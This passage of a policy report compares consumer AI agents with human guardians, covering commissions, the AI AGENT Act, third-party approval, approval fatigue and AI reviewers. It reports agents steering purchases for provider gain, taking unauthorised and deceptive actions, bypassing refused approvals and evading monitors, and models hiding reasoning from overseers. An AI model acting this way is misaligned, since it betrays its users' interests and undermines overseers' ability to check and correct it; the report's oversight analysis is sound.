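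Critics also doubt that a company can be loyal to users while it makes money from influencing them. Lange summarises this objection, which legal scholars raised against an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". They argued that the conflict was built into the business, that nobody could enforce the duty across so many users, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Marks thinks the proposal failed for another reason: platforms lacked the defined purpose and the delegation from users that fiduciary law requires, both of which AI agents have.

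Genasci Smith's team points out that doctors and financial firms already combine duties to patients and clients with duties to shareholders. This answer is reasonable where the conflict comes from a commission, because the company can refuse it. It is less convincing where, as Lange concedes, the company's commercial target has also shaped the model's training.

### Commissions, advertising and other sources of conflict

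In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget and has no reason to complain. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

If the seller pays a 5% commission, the company earns $22.50 and the user loses $25. Hardly anyone would sue over $25, even after discovering the loss. But over a million such purchases, the company would collect $22.5 million.

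Companies can create such a preference without retraining the model by adding it to the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with the user's request and that the user normally does not see. Riedl and Desai cite OpenAI's February 2025 specification for model behaviour, which ranked the instructions of the platform and the developer above those of the user. Such a ranking can stop users from overriding safety rules, but a guardian who put a shop's instructions above the dependent person's would soon be removed.

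Advertising creates much the same conflict, except that the payment may not be tied to a particular sale. Erickson gives the example of someone who asks about small-business loans on a platform that has received funding from payday lenders. He would require the assistant to disclose the funding, and to decline to advise if the conflict were serious enough.

Some companies that provide AI agents also sell products themselves. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys goods from other websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 it combined this with other features in "Alexa for Shopping", which draws on the customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. According to the Stanford brief, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect the recommendations. Amazon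 has an obvious incentive to favour itself, though the brief does not show that it has done so.

Engagement targets create a conflict of interest even when no seller is involved. Lange separates three kinds of measurement that a developer might use to improve an assistant. Signals of real benefit to the user cause no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect guide because people tend to reward an assistant for agreeing with them. A developer that relies on these scores is at first only careless, but it becomes disloyal if it knows they are misleading and doesn't fix the problem because a fix would reduce engagement. Targets tied to retention or revenue are a conflict of interest from the start. A lonely man with dementia who talks to his agent for six hours a day would count as a success on such a target. If the agent can also spend his money, its tendency to agree with him can cost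 him a lot.

Lange treats a conflicted judgment as a breach even if nobody suffers harm, as English law did in the case of the Romford market lease. He argues that the developer should eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise it should stop the conflict from influencing decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If neither is possible, it should stop the conflicted activity. He admits that the second option is difficult for AI assistants, because current methods cannot easily separate engagement from the rest of what the model learned.

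One provider may also serve both sides of a sale. In the OpenAI specification, an assistant that represents a seller declines to discuss a competitor's product, which is proper for a seller's representative. Suppose the same provider also runs the buyer's agent. The provider then knows that the buyer would pay up to $500 and that the seller would accept $400. If it earns a percentage of each sale, it earns more when the price is close to $500. German law would not let a human representative represent both sides without permission. A ban on sharing information between the two agents would help, but the provider would still benefit from a higher price.

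Finally, the conflict may come from the trainer's values. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that buys a record player from the more expensive of two shops because that shop campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause that matches the agent's training. Nobody has made money from the choice, so rules about personal gain would not cover it, as in the Japanese case of the uncle's company. Some users would approve of the choice, so the fair course is to ask them first. An agent acting for someone who cannot answer should follow that person's known values, as a Washington conservator must.

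### Telling disloyalty from error

A customer can't tell from the receipt alone why an agent made a bad purchase. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. This was probably a mistake, but the receipt would have been the same if the shop had paid to get the order.

Agents also do things that nobody authorised. Genasci Smith and her co-authors report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unauthorised actions outside the testing parameters in 19 of 122 test cases, about 16%. These actions included attempts to deceive real people. This is good evidence that an agent may exceed its instructions, but it does not measure how often agents favour the companies that run them. The $425 and $450 prices do not measure this either, because they are hypothetical, nor does the account of Amazon,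 which describes a motive.

An experiment could isolate steering by giving an agent the same requests with and without a commercial instruction. Suppose researchers ask an agent 1,000 times to buy identical goods from one of two sellers whose prices differ by $25. The agent picks the cheaper seller in 95% of cases without the instruction and in 60% with it. Choosing the more expensive seller in 5% of cases without the instruction is error. The increase of 35 percentage points with the instruction is steering, which costs customers an average of $8.75 per purchase.

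Outside researchers can run this test with instructions they write themselves. That would show whether a model obeys a disloyal instruction, but finding out whether any company has given it one requires seeing the company's own instructions and contracts. These records may make a conflicted AI agent easier to investigate than a conflicted guardian, whose motives nobody can inspect. Preferences a model acquired in training are much harder to find. Goodman (2026) warns in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that keeping agents faithful, and verifying that they have stayed so, is a very hard technical problem even for well-meaning providers.

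### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published a draft law on consumer AI agents on 29 June 2026. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that he introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051 and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Stanford brief, dated August, still calls it a discussion draft. The bill was pending in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it later in July. The firm's account of the introduced bill follows the same structure as the June text from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

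The bill would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms, which the June draft defines as those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Amazon, for example, would have to let a customer's independent agent shop there on fair terms. Goodman explains that if the customer used Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa acted in the customer's interests.

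The announcement *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) promises that agents will have to act in users' best interests, and a one-page summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) refers to "fiduciary-like" behaviour. The June draft uses neither expression. It forbids an agent from managing a user's affairs in a way that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It also requires the agent to protect the user's data and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

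Read literally, the ban on self-dealing does not cover a commission that benefits the provider, because the draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software, separate from its provider. A regulator would probably read the ban more broadly, and the $450 purchase would in any case breach the user's reasonable expectation of getting the lower price. Congress could still remove the doubt by naming the provider in the ban. The ban is also narrower than the rule for trustees because it requires a detriment to the user.

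The strongest protection is that nobody can waive the duties, whether by contract, terms of service or any form of user consent. A child who clicks "accept" is still protected, as is a mother whose son clicks it on her behalf. The draft also bars providers from selling a customer's data or using it for advertising, even with permission, whereas the Stanford proposal would allow this with informed consent. Some capable customers would trade their data for a free agent, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. Those charges would be a burden for people with little money. But a provider often cannot tell which customers are capable, so an exception for consent would leave the others unprotected.

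Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for their own compliance, much as an English litigation friend signs a certificate about conflicts of interest. The FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft does not clearly bar the agent from operating in the meantime.

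Certifiers would publish standards and assess agents periodically. A certified agent would be presumed to comply unless the FTC rebutted this with evidence. A certifier may not belong to a provider or platform or earn most of its revenue from any single one. A certifier that received half its income from each of two providers would still qualify, although it would have a strong incentive not to offend either. A limit on total income from the industry would be stricter, but somebody else would have to pay for the assessments.

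The FTC could remove a provider from the register, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. This works well for small losses spread across many users, because a company that overcharged a million people by $25 would face a million violations. It works less well for one large loss, because the draft attributes violations to the provider where there is a "pattern or practice", and an agent that empties one person's savings may not amount to a pattern. The FTC could still deregister the provider, or fine it for lacking reasonable safeguards. But users could not sue under the draft themselves, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

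The law firm also notes that the bill assumes agents will enter a platform through a separate interface, and does not address agents that control the user's browser and appear to be the user. Many people who help a relative online already log in as that relative, so an agent that works the same way would be the easiest kind for a family to set up.

### Protections that need a capable user

The June draft does not mention guardians or people who lack capacity. It mentions children only in the names of existing privacy laws that it leaves in force. Several of its safeguards rely on the user being able to start, check and stop the agent.

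| Protection in the June draft | What the user has to do | Difficulty for a dependent person |
|---|---|---|
| Express authorisation | Choose the agent and set its limits | May be unable to authorise it validly |
| Real-time records of actions | Request and understand them | May not know that they exist, or what a normal price is |
| Revocation | Withdraw consent | May forget that the agent is running |
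| Complaint to the FTC | Notice a problem and report it | The draft does not list relatives among those who can complain |
| Ban on waiving the duties | Nothing | None |
| Ban on using data for advertising | Nothing | Someone still has to discover a breach |
| Registration and certification | Nothing | The assessor may test the agent only with capable users |

The draft defines a custodial user agent as one that a user has "expressly authorized". If a woman with advanced dementia taps a button to start an agent, her authorisation may be invalid. Read literally, the definition would then exclude the agent, and its provider would escape the duties when she most needed their protection. Congress could prevent this by applying the duties to any agent that acts as if it had a user's authority.

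A guardian, deputy or attorney with suitable powers could probably authorise the agent and request its records under the ordinary law of representation. The draft would be clearer if it said so, since a cautious provider might otherwise refuse to show a person's records to their deputy. This would also help parents, although a 16-year-old may have good reasons to keep some conversations private.

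Access for relatives also has risks. The agent does not have to supply records that the user has told it to delete. A son who uses his mother's login to buy things for himself could tell the agent to delete the records, and it could not easily detect that the instruction was not hers. If an agent handles money, the provider should keep a copy of payment records for a fixed period, even if the user asks to delete them. This would intrude slightly on capable users' privacy, but banks already keep such records, and without them a deputy appointed later would have little chance of tracing the son's purchases.

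## Approval, substitutes and review for a conflicted AI agent

Suppose a woman with dementia needs care at home, and her AI agent finds two plans that would suit her equally well. One costs 24,000 a year. The other costs 27,600 and pays the agent's provider a 5% commission, or 1,380. The agent signs her up for the more expensive plan, so she pays an extra 3,600 a year. The agent's provider gains far less than she loses, because most of the extra money goes to the care company.

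Each of the four tools that courts use for conflicted guardians could be adapted to her agent. AI companies already use parts of them, and researchers have proposed other parts. The parts marked as extensions in the table are this report's own adaptations of guardianship law, meant to test how far the comparison holds.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Who gets notice | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
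| Lapse of authority | The provider has a financial interest in the choice | The woman's representative, or a contact she named | Nobody, because the agent has to stop | Refusing service in a conflict is a published proposal. Automatic loss of authority is an extension. |
| Approval | The decision is on a fixed list | The approver, before the agent acts | A human other than the woman | Approval by the user exists. Approval by someone else is an extension. |
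| Substitute | The agent's authority over one matter has lapsed | The representative and the businesses involved | An agent from an unconnected provider, or a person | Extension |
| Review | Random sampling, or a warning sign | The representative and the provider | The reviewer can suspend the agent, and the representative or a regulator can restart it | Audits are a published proposal, and automated monitoring exists. An outsider's power to suspend is an extension. |

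### Lapse of authority

Under a rule like the Swiss one for deputies, the agent would lose its authority over the care contract as soon as its provider stood to gain from one of the plans. It could still order her groceries, but if it signed the care contract anyway, the contract would not bind her.

Two existing proposals are similar to making the contract ineffective, but they cover only how the developer and its assistant should behave. Lange's last resort is for the developer to stop the conflicted activity, and Erickson's is for the assistant to decline to advise. Erickson also suggests requiring disclosure whenever a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised. Making the contract ineffective also gives the care company a reason to ask who is paying whom.

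A lapse of authority could work better for AI agents than for people. Outsiders usually cannot tell that a Swiss deputy has lost power over a matter, and today the same would be true of an AI agent that logs in with the user's own password. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry short-lived digital credentials that cover a single task and can be revoked at any time. A bank or hospital could then check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the agent may do. If the woman's agent had no credential for care contracts, the care company would see that before signing. Senator Warner's draft law would require NIST, the US standards agency, to develop such credentials, but the Stanford team points out that it would not require providers to use them.

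The rule would be easy to avoid if it covered only commissions. A care company could pay the provider a flat annual marketing fee that isn't linked to any one customer. The rule should therefore cover any payment from any business the agent is comparing. Even then, it wouldn't cover a preference the model picked up in training, which leaves no payment record.

But under a broad trigger, if most shops pay the provider something, the agent loses its authority over most shopping, and the woman may go without food. An exemption for small purchases would fix this, and little would be at stake, since a 5% commission on groceries costing 40 is only 2. Small overcharges across many users would then need a different remedy, such as fines.

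### Approval by someone other than the user

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of agent security, counted 15 commercial systems that already pause for a human decision during a task. Some ask about each action, and others about a whole plan. The Stanford team's proposed legal duty to ask would apply only to high-stakes actions, where mistakes are especially severe and hard to reverse, because a general duty would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

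In the Stanford proposal, the user gives consent. The woman with dementia would probably press "yes", so her agent needs a different approver, such as her attorney, her deputy or a relative she chose while she was well. Decisions that need approval could include care contracts, loans, large gifts and the sale of her home, and she might face five of these in a year. The agent would wait for an answer rather than treat silence as approval, and a second approver would take over if the first did not reply.

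Her son can approve sensibly only if he sees the right information. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a 2026 paper on approval design, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request to pay a care company 2,300 a month looks reasonable for home care. The son would object only if he knew about the commission and about the plan that offers the same care for 2,000 a month. If the agent chooses what to show him, he is in the position of a judge who sees only the conservator's papers. The request should therefore include every quotation the agent received, in the care companies' own words, and disclose any payment to the provider.

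Approval can also fail after he answers. The same paper cites research in which an agent carried out a different action from the one the user approved. A bank could prevent this by releasing money only if the payee and amount match the approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If the son rejects the expensive plan, the agent should lose its authority over the whole matter until he answers a new request. Otherwise, it may sign the same contract through a broker.

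The son may have a conflict of interest too. Requiring his approval protects his mother against the provider's interest in spending too much, but if he expects to inherit, it doesn't stop him from choosing a worse plan at 15,000.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive constant requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and attributes it to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asking permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading the requests.

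In a more informative test, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's data. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89%. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used the results to justify approving most commands automatically. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the classifier still lets 11% of dangerous commands through.

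Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but even fresh testers missed about 83%. So sending the son fewer requests would not be enough if he could not understand them. Showing him whole plans might help, since users in the same data rejected 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of its individual requests. People may simply have stronger opinions about plans, but a son who sees a whole care plan once is still more likely to notice a problem than one who approves 12 monthly payments.

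Other studies point to badly designed requests. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a small 2026 study with 16 participants recruited through mailing lists and LinkedIn, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect.

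Standing rules could reduce the number of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a 2026 experiment, participants set one rule for each type of consequence before a simulated day began. While she was well, the woman might have set a limit of 25,000 a year for care, which would have stopped the plan at 27,600. But earlier research cited in that paper found that a permission set in advance may not suit later circumstances. If care prices rose by 5%, the cheaper plan would cost 25,200 and also exceed the limit, so her representative would need the power to update the rule.

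### A substitute for one contract

If the agent's authority lapses, somebody still has to arrange the woman's care. This could be a person or an agent from a provider unconnected to either care company. The substitute would receive a credential that covered only this contract and expired when it was signed. Her usual agent would keep its other tasks but lose access to this matter.

*Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems*, from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, suggests that non-profit bodies could run agents without payments from sellers, under governance and data rules that keep each body's main obligation to the user. It says these agents would still need human oversight. Such an agent might also serve as a temporary substitute, though the paper proposes it for ordinary consumer use.

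The conflicted provider should not choose its own replacement, for the same reason a widow should not choose who bargains with her over the house. Her representative could choose, or a regulator could keep a list and assign the next name on it. The substitute's provider would have to declare any payments from the care companies.

The handover is a less obvious weakness. The substitute needs to know what care the woman requires, and the quickest source is the agent it is replacing. If that agent lists a requirement that only the expensive plan meets, such as a particular brand of alarm, even an honest substitute will choose that plan. The description of her needs should come from her doctor or a care assessment.

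Whether a substitute is worthwhile also depends on its cost. If agents steer 10% of such choices, a perfect substitute would save an average of 360 per contract, enough to justify a fee of 200. If they steer 5%, it would save 180, which is less than the fee. A substitute would never be worthwhile for groceries.

### What a review is worth

A reviewer leaves the agent in charge and checks a sample of its decisions. Participants in an April 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School proposed independent "agent audits" and simulations that would test whether an agent puts its user first, according to Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*. Simulations could catch a disloyal agent before anyone lost money. But a provider could sign a new commission deal after its agent passes the test, so a reviewer also needs records of real purchases.

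Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial tie to the developer, can access its training data, monitoring systems and cost models, and have the authority to publish what they find. The Stanford team would require companies to report incidents involving financial damage or unauthorised actions to the Federal Trade Commission, with shorter deadlines for more serious ones. These proposals could be extended to let the reviewer suspend one person's agent immediately, as a German court can suspend an attorney's power while a monitoring custodian investigates.

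Whether a review is worth paying for depends on how often agents steer care-plan choices. Suppose they steer 10% of choices and a review catches 60% of those cases in time to cancel the contract. Each review then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × 3,600 = 216, so a review that costs 150 is worthwhile. If agents steer only 5% of choices, the average saving is 108, which is less than the review costs. The break-even steering rate is just under 7%.

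The timing of a review matters as much as its accuracy. A review that finds the problem six months into the contract can prevent only half of the first year's loss, so at a steering rate of 10% it would also save 108. The best time to check a care contract is before it starts or during any cancellation period.

A regulator would not know the steering rate at the start, but could estimate it by reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen contracts. The review would cost 150,000 and uncover about 60 cases of steering if the rate were 10%, or 30 if it were 5%. That cost is reasonable because the findings would apply to every user.

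Reviews may also deter steering, but only if the penalty for being caught is large enough. If every contract is reviewed and the provider only has to return the commission when caught, it keeps 1,380 in four cases out of ten and makes an average profit of 552 on each steered choice. An additional penalty of more than 920 for each case caught would remove that profit. If the reviewer checks only one contract in ten, the chance of being caught falls to 6%, and the penalty would have to exceed 21,620.

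Suspension can also do harm. If the reviewer stops the whole agent, the agent will no longer pay her electricity bill. It is safer to suspend only the care contract, unless there are signs of wider problems, and to tell her representative the same day. The provider should be able to reply, because the expensive plan may have an advantage that the reviewer overlooked.

### Why a second AI may repeat the mistake

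Human reviewers are expensive, so companies often use AI instead. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now commonly monitor other models' actions. A provider might add a second AI reviewer, hoping it will notice what the first one misses.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each misses 10% of problems. If their errors are independent, both miss the same problem in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. If their errors are correlated, the chance is p² + r × p × (1 − p), where p is the share each misses and r is the correlation, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same problem in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.5% of cases. The second reviewer then reduces missed problems by nearly half, but a company that assumed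 independence would expect a 90% reduction.

The care-plan review is less accurate. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of steering would catch 84% between them if they were independent, but 72% if they had a correlation of 0.5. At a steering rate of 10%, adding the second reviewer would save about 86 per contract in the independent case and 43 in the correlated one. A second reviewer who cost 50 per contract would be worth adding only if independent.

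A correlation of 0.5 is within the range researchers have measured. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%.

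Choosing a model from another company helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, a 2026 study of AI labelling for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the panel outperformed every individual judge. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, another 2026 study of AI judges, found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the instructions or the training run did not eliminate the shared errors.

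Models' tendency to make the same mistakes does not seem to disappear as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models, including recent ones, by how much structure their written answers shared. Even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. A regulator could use a measure like this to choose reviewers, instead of relying on which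 company made them.

Majority voting is a poor way to combine such reviewers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, though, at least one model had the right answer. It may therefore be better to let any one reviewer's objection send a care contract to a human. This works with two or three reviewers, but with 15, nearly every contract would draw an objection and the human would soon suffer from approval fatigue.

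These studies tested general knowledge and judgment, and none tested whether models could detect a commission. Another company's model has one clear advantage at that task because it does not receive the provider's hidden instruction to favour a seller. But it is more likely to share the agent's honest mistakes, such as taking a polished brochure as proof of better care. Ordinary software, without a language model, could flag every contract in which the chosen seller paid the provider and a cheaper offer was available. Somebody would still have to decide whether the two plans were equal.

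### AI judges that prefer their own answers

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also favour the agent's work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did. The average gap was 1.22 places out of eight, ranging from 0.32 to 2.94 across models. Because the comparison uses rankings of the same answers, a model does not appear biased merely for writing good ones.

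The models showed this bias even though the main test hid who had written each answer, and revealing the names reduced it by only 0.09 places. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference. Models also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than models outside the family did, although this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that models rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not whose rankings are right.

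The preference may come from style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of grading against set criteria, found that the bias was stronger where a judge recognised an output as its own. A reviewer may find the agent's recommendation of the expensive plan unusually convincing if it would have written the same one. The reviewer would do better to compare the care companies' quotations without seeing the agent's explanation.

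A company can easily improve a model's review of its own actions by opening a separate session for each review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models were more likely to overlook a risky action when it appeared as their own earlier step in the conversation than when they saw the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had produced the action did not by itself cause the bias. A separate session does not make the reviewer independent, since the provider still writes its instructions.

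### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. If the woman's agent wrote that it was choosing the expensive plan because of the commission, the reviewer would have direct evidence of motive, which a court almost never has against a guardian.

This evidence is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening. It says models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the underlying technical report, add that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

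OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly reports that better general training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that later stages of training can increase its control over what it does write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can catch a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

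A reviewer should therefore treat a suspicious explanation as evidence but give an innocent one little weight, much as a court would treat a conservator's own account. The quotations, the payment and the commission are harder to disguise, especially if the reviewer gets them from the care companies and the bank. Records of actions have limits too. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak test environments, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. A care contract is easier to check than a cyberattack, because the reviewer knows in advance which payment to look for.

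### The privacy cost of review

A review lets another stranger see private details of the woman's life. The records of an agent that arranges her care may include her diagnosis, her bank balance and what she says about her son. Lange observes that a developer's duty to look for harm is also a form of power over users, because the developer must watch them more closely to find harms they cannot see themselves.

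The reviewer could start with the prices, the dates and any payments to the provider. These would show that her agent had passed over a cheaper plan, but not whether the plans were equal. If she wakes at night and the expensive plan includes a night carer, the extra 3,600 may be well spent, and the reviewer can learn this only from her care needs. It would be sensible to open her care records only after the prices look questionable, and to keep private conversations closed unless they are relevant to the contract.

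Limiting what the agent collects would also help. The Stanford team wants federal law to restrict agents to the data and access they need to carry out the user's instruction. An agent that never read her messages could not expose them in a review. But the records that remain must be complete, because a provider could otherwise delete the rejected quotation and say it was protecting her privacy.

Her son should not automatically see everything the reviewer sees. To approve a care plan, he needs the offers, their prices and a description of the care. He does not need a conversation in which she told the agent she was afraid of him, and sending it to him could put her in danger. If the reviewer finds such a conversation, the reviewer should be able to take it to a court or an adult protection agency instead.

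## When an AI agent fails or its user loses capacity

If an AI agent manages a woman's money and its provider goes bankrupt, the payments stop, and she may find out only when the electricity company threatens to cut her off. If she develops dementia while the agent keeps working, it goes on making payments, including for things she no longer uses. Her family may suspect nothing for years, because unpaid bills are a common warning sign of dementia and the agent is still paying hers.

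### Moxie and GPT-4o

In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its AI robot for children, would probably stop working within days. Parents had paid several hundred dollars for it, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug* reported that Moxie's users included children with special needs. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes videos of children crying as their parents tried to explain why the robot would no longer talk to them.

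Embodied's *Closing FAQs* blamed the closure on an investor who had withdrawn at the last minute. Moxie could not work without the company's servers, and the terms of service allowed Embodied to end the service at any time without notice. Embodied offered no refunds, but said that if it sold its assets, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days. Parents who had bought on credit had to contact the lender about their remaining payments. Embodied supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

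The servers in fact ran until 30 January 2025, about seven weeks after the announcement. By then former engineers had produced OpenMoxie, software that runs the robot from a family's own computer. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install an update before the servers closed, and sent them to an online forum for help because the company had no support staff left. A robot that missed the update could not use OpenMoxie, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*. OpenMoxie gave families with a technically confident parent a way to keep their robot running, but a child could not have set it up alone.

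OpenAI gave 15 days' notice when it retired GPT-4o, a model that some people used as a romantic partner or their main source of comfort, as VentureBeat reported. It had first removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It then promised substantial notice of any future removal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

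Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In a service with 500 million daily users, that would be 500,000 people. Most of them presumably had capacity, and they could switch to OpenAI's newer models.

Neither product ran anyone's household, so these cases don't show what happens when an agent that pays bills disappears. But the notice periods would be too short for a dependent person who has no attorney. In Washington State, an adult normally gets at least 14 days' notice of a hearing on appointing an emergency guardian, so with 15 days' warning, a relative would have one day to discover the problem and apply.

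For agents that handle money, 90 days would be a more reasonable minimum. A bankrupt company cannot afford to keep its servers running that long, but providers could buy a bond in advance, as conservators do. If an agent costs 5 a month to run, a provider with 100,000 users would need a bond of about 1.5 million to cover three months.

### Updates, outages and lost access

An agent can also change while the service continues. Lange cites a study of Replika, an AI companion whose developer altered its behaviour in an update without telling users. The share of posts in the user community that were about mental health then rose roughly fivefold. Upset people are more likely to post, so the number of unwell users may not have risen fivefold, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

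With a shopping agent, the harm could be less visible. Suppose an update makes the agent of a man with dementia look for better value, and it replaces his usual soup with a cheaper brand. If he does not recognise the tin, he may not eat it. Lange would require developers to announce material changes in advance, give reasons and allow a transition period. For this man, the notice would also have to go to someone who could act on it. Urgent security fixes could not wait, but the provider could still report them afterwards.

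A brief outage is usually harmless unless it interrupts a payment. If the agent sends 900 in rent and loses its connection before the bank confirms, it might pay again when it restarts. It should check the bank's record before paying again, and ask a person if the record is unclear.

An agent may also lose access to a shop or bank even when its own servers are working. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act from Senator Mark Warner's office lets a large platform block an agent that fails its privacy and security standards, and gives the agent's provider 14 days to fix the problem. The platform must notify the provider and report the denial to the FTC, but the draft does not require anyone to tell the user. A dependent person's grocery orders could therefore stop for two weeks without the family hearing about it.

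Removing a disloyal provider from the FTC's register would cut off all its users at once. The draft leaves the procedure to the FTC and does not require a transition period. Unless the agent is stealing, it would be safer to immediately stop the provider from taking new customers and give existing users time to move.

### An agent that goes on spending

A human agent without a durable power of attorney, such as the nephew paying his aunt's bills, loses authority when he learns that her incapacity is permanent. How this applies to an AI agent depends on the software's legal status.

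Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. On this view, an order from the woman's agent is her own order, and the agent has no separate authority that her incapacity could end. Under ordinary English contract law, the purchase would then stand unless the shop had reason to know of her incapacity. An online shop that receives a correct order from software gets no sign of the confusion a shopkeeper might notice in person.

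If a court instead treated the provider as her agent, the provider would lose its authority when it had notice of her incapacity. It is unclear what would count as notice, since the software may have read a letter from a memory clinic that no employee has seen. If only employees' knowledge counts, the provider has a reason not to check what the software has read. Lange, writing about the duty of care, argues that a developer evades that duty if it designs a system so that it cannot learn what it ought to know. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act does not address when an agent can legally bind its user.

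Neither approach works well for the woman. Suppose her agent keeps renewing 12 subscriptions she no longer uses, at 15 a month each. After 18 months it has wasted 3,240. Ending its authority completely would have saved that money, but her home insurance might have lapsed, and a fire could then cost her far more. The agent should therefore stop some kinds of spending and continue others.

### What a human attorney can do

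A durable power of attorney solves much of the legal problem if the woman signed one before she lost capacity. An attorney with general authority over her finances can normally make and cancel contracts for her, and so can instruct the AI agent or end the service.

The attorney can also keep using the AI agent, but remains responsible for the user's affairs. The US Uniform Power of Attorney Act allows attorneys to delegate their authority only if the document expressly permits it. Using software to pay bills that the attorney has approved is much like setting up a standing order at a bank, but letting it choose the user's care home would delegate a judgment that the user trusted the attorney to make.

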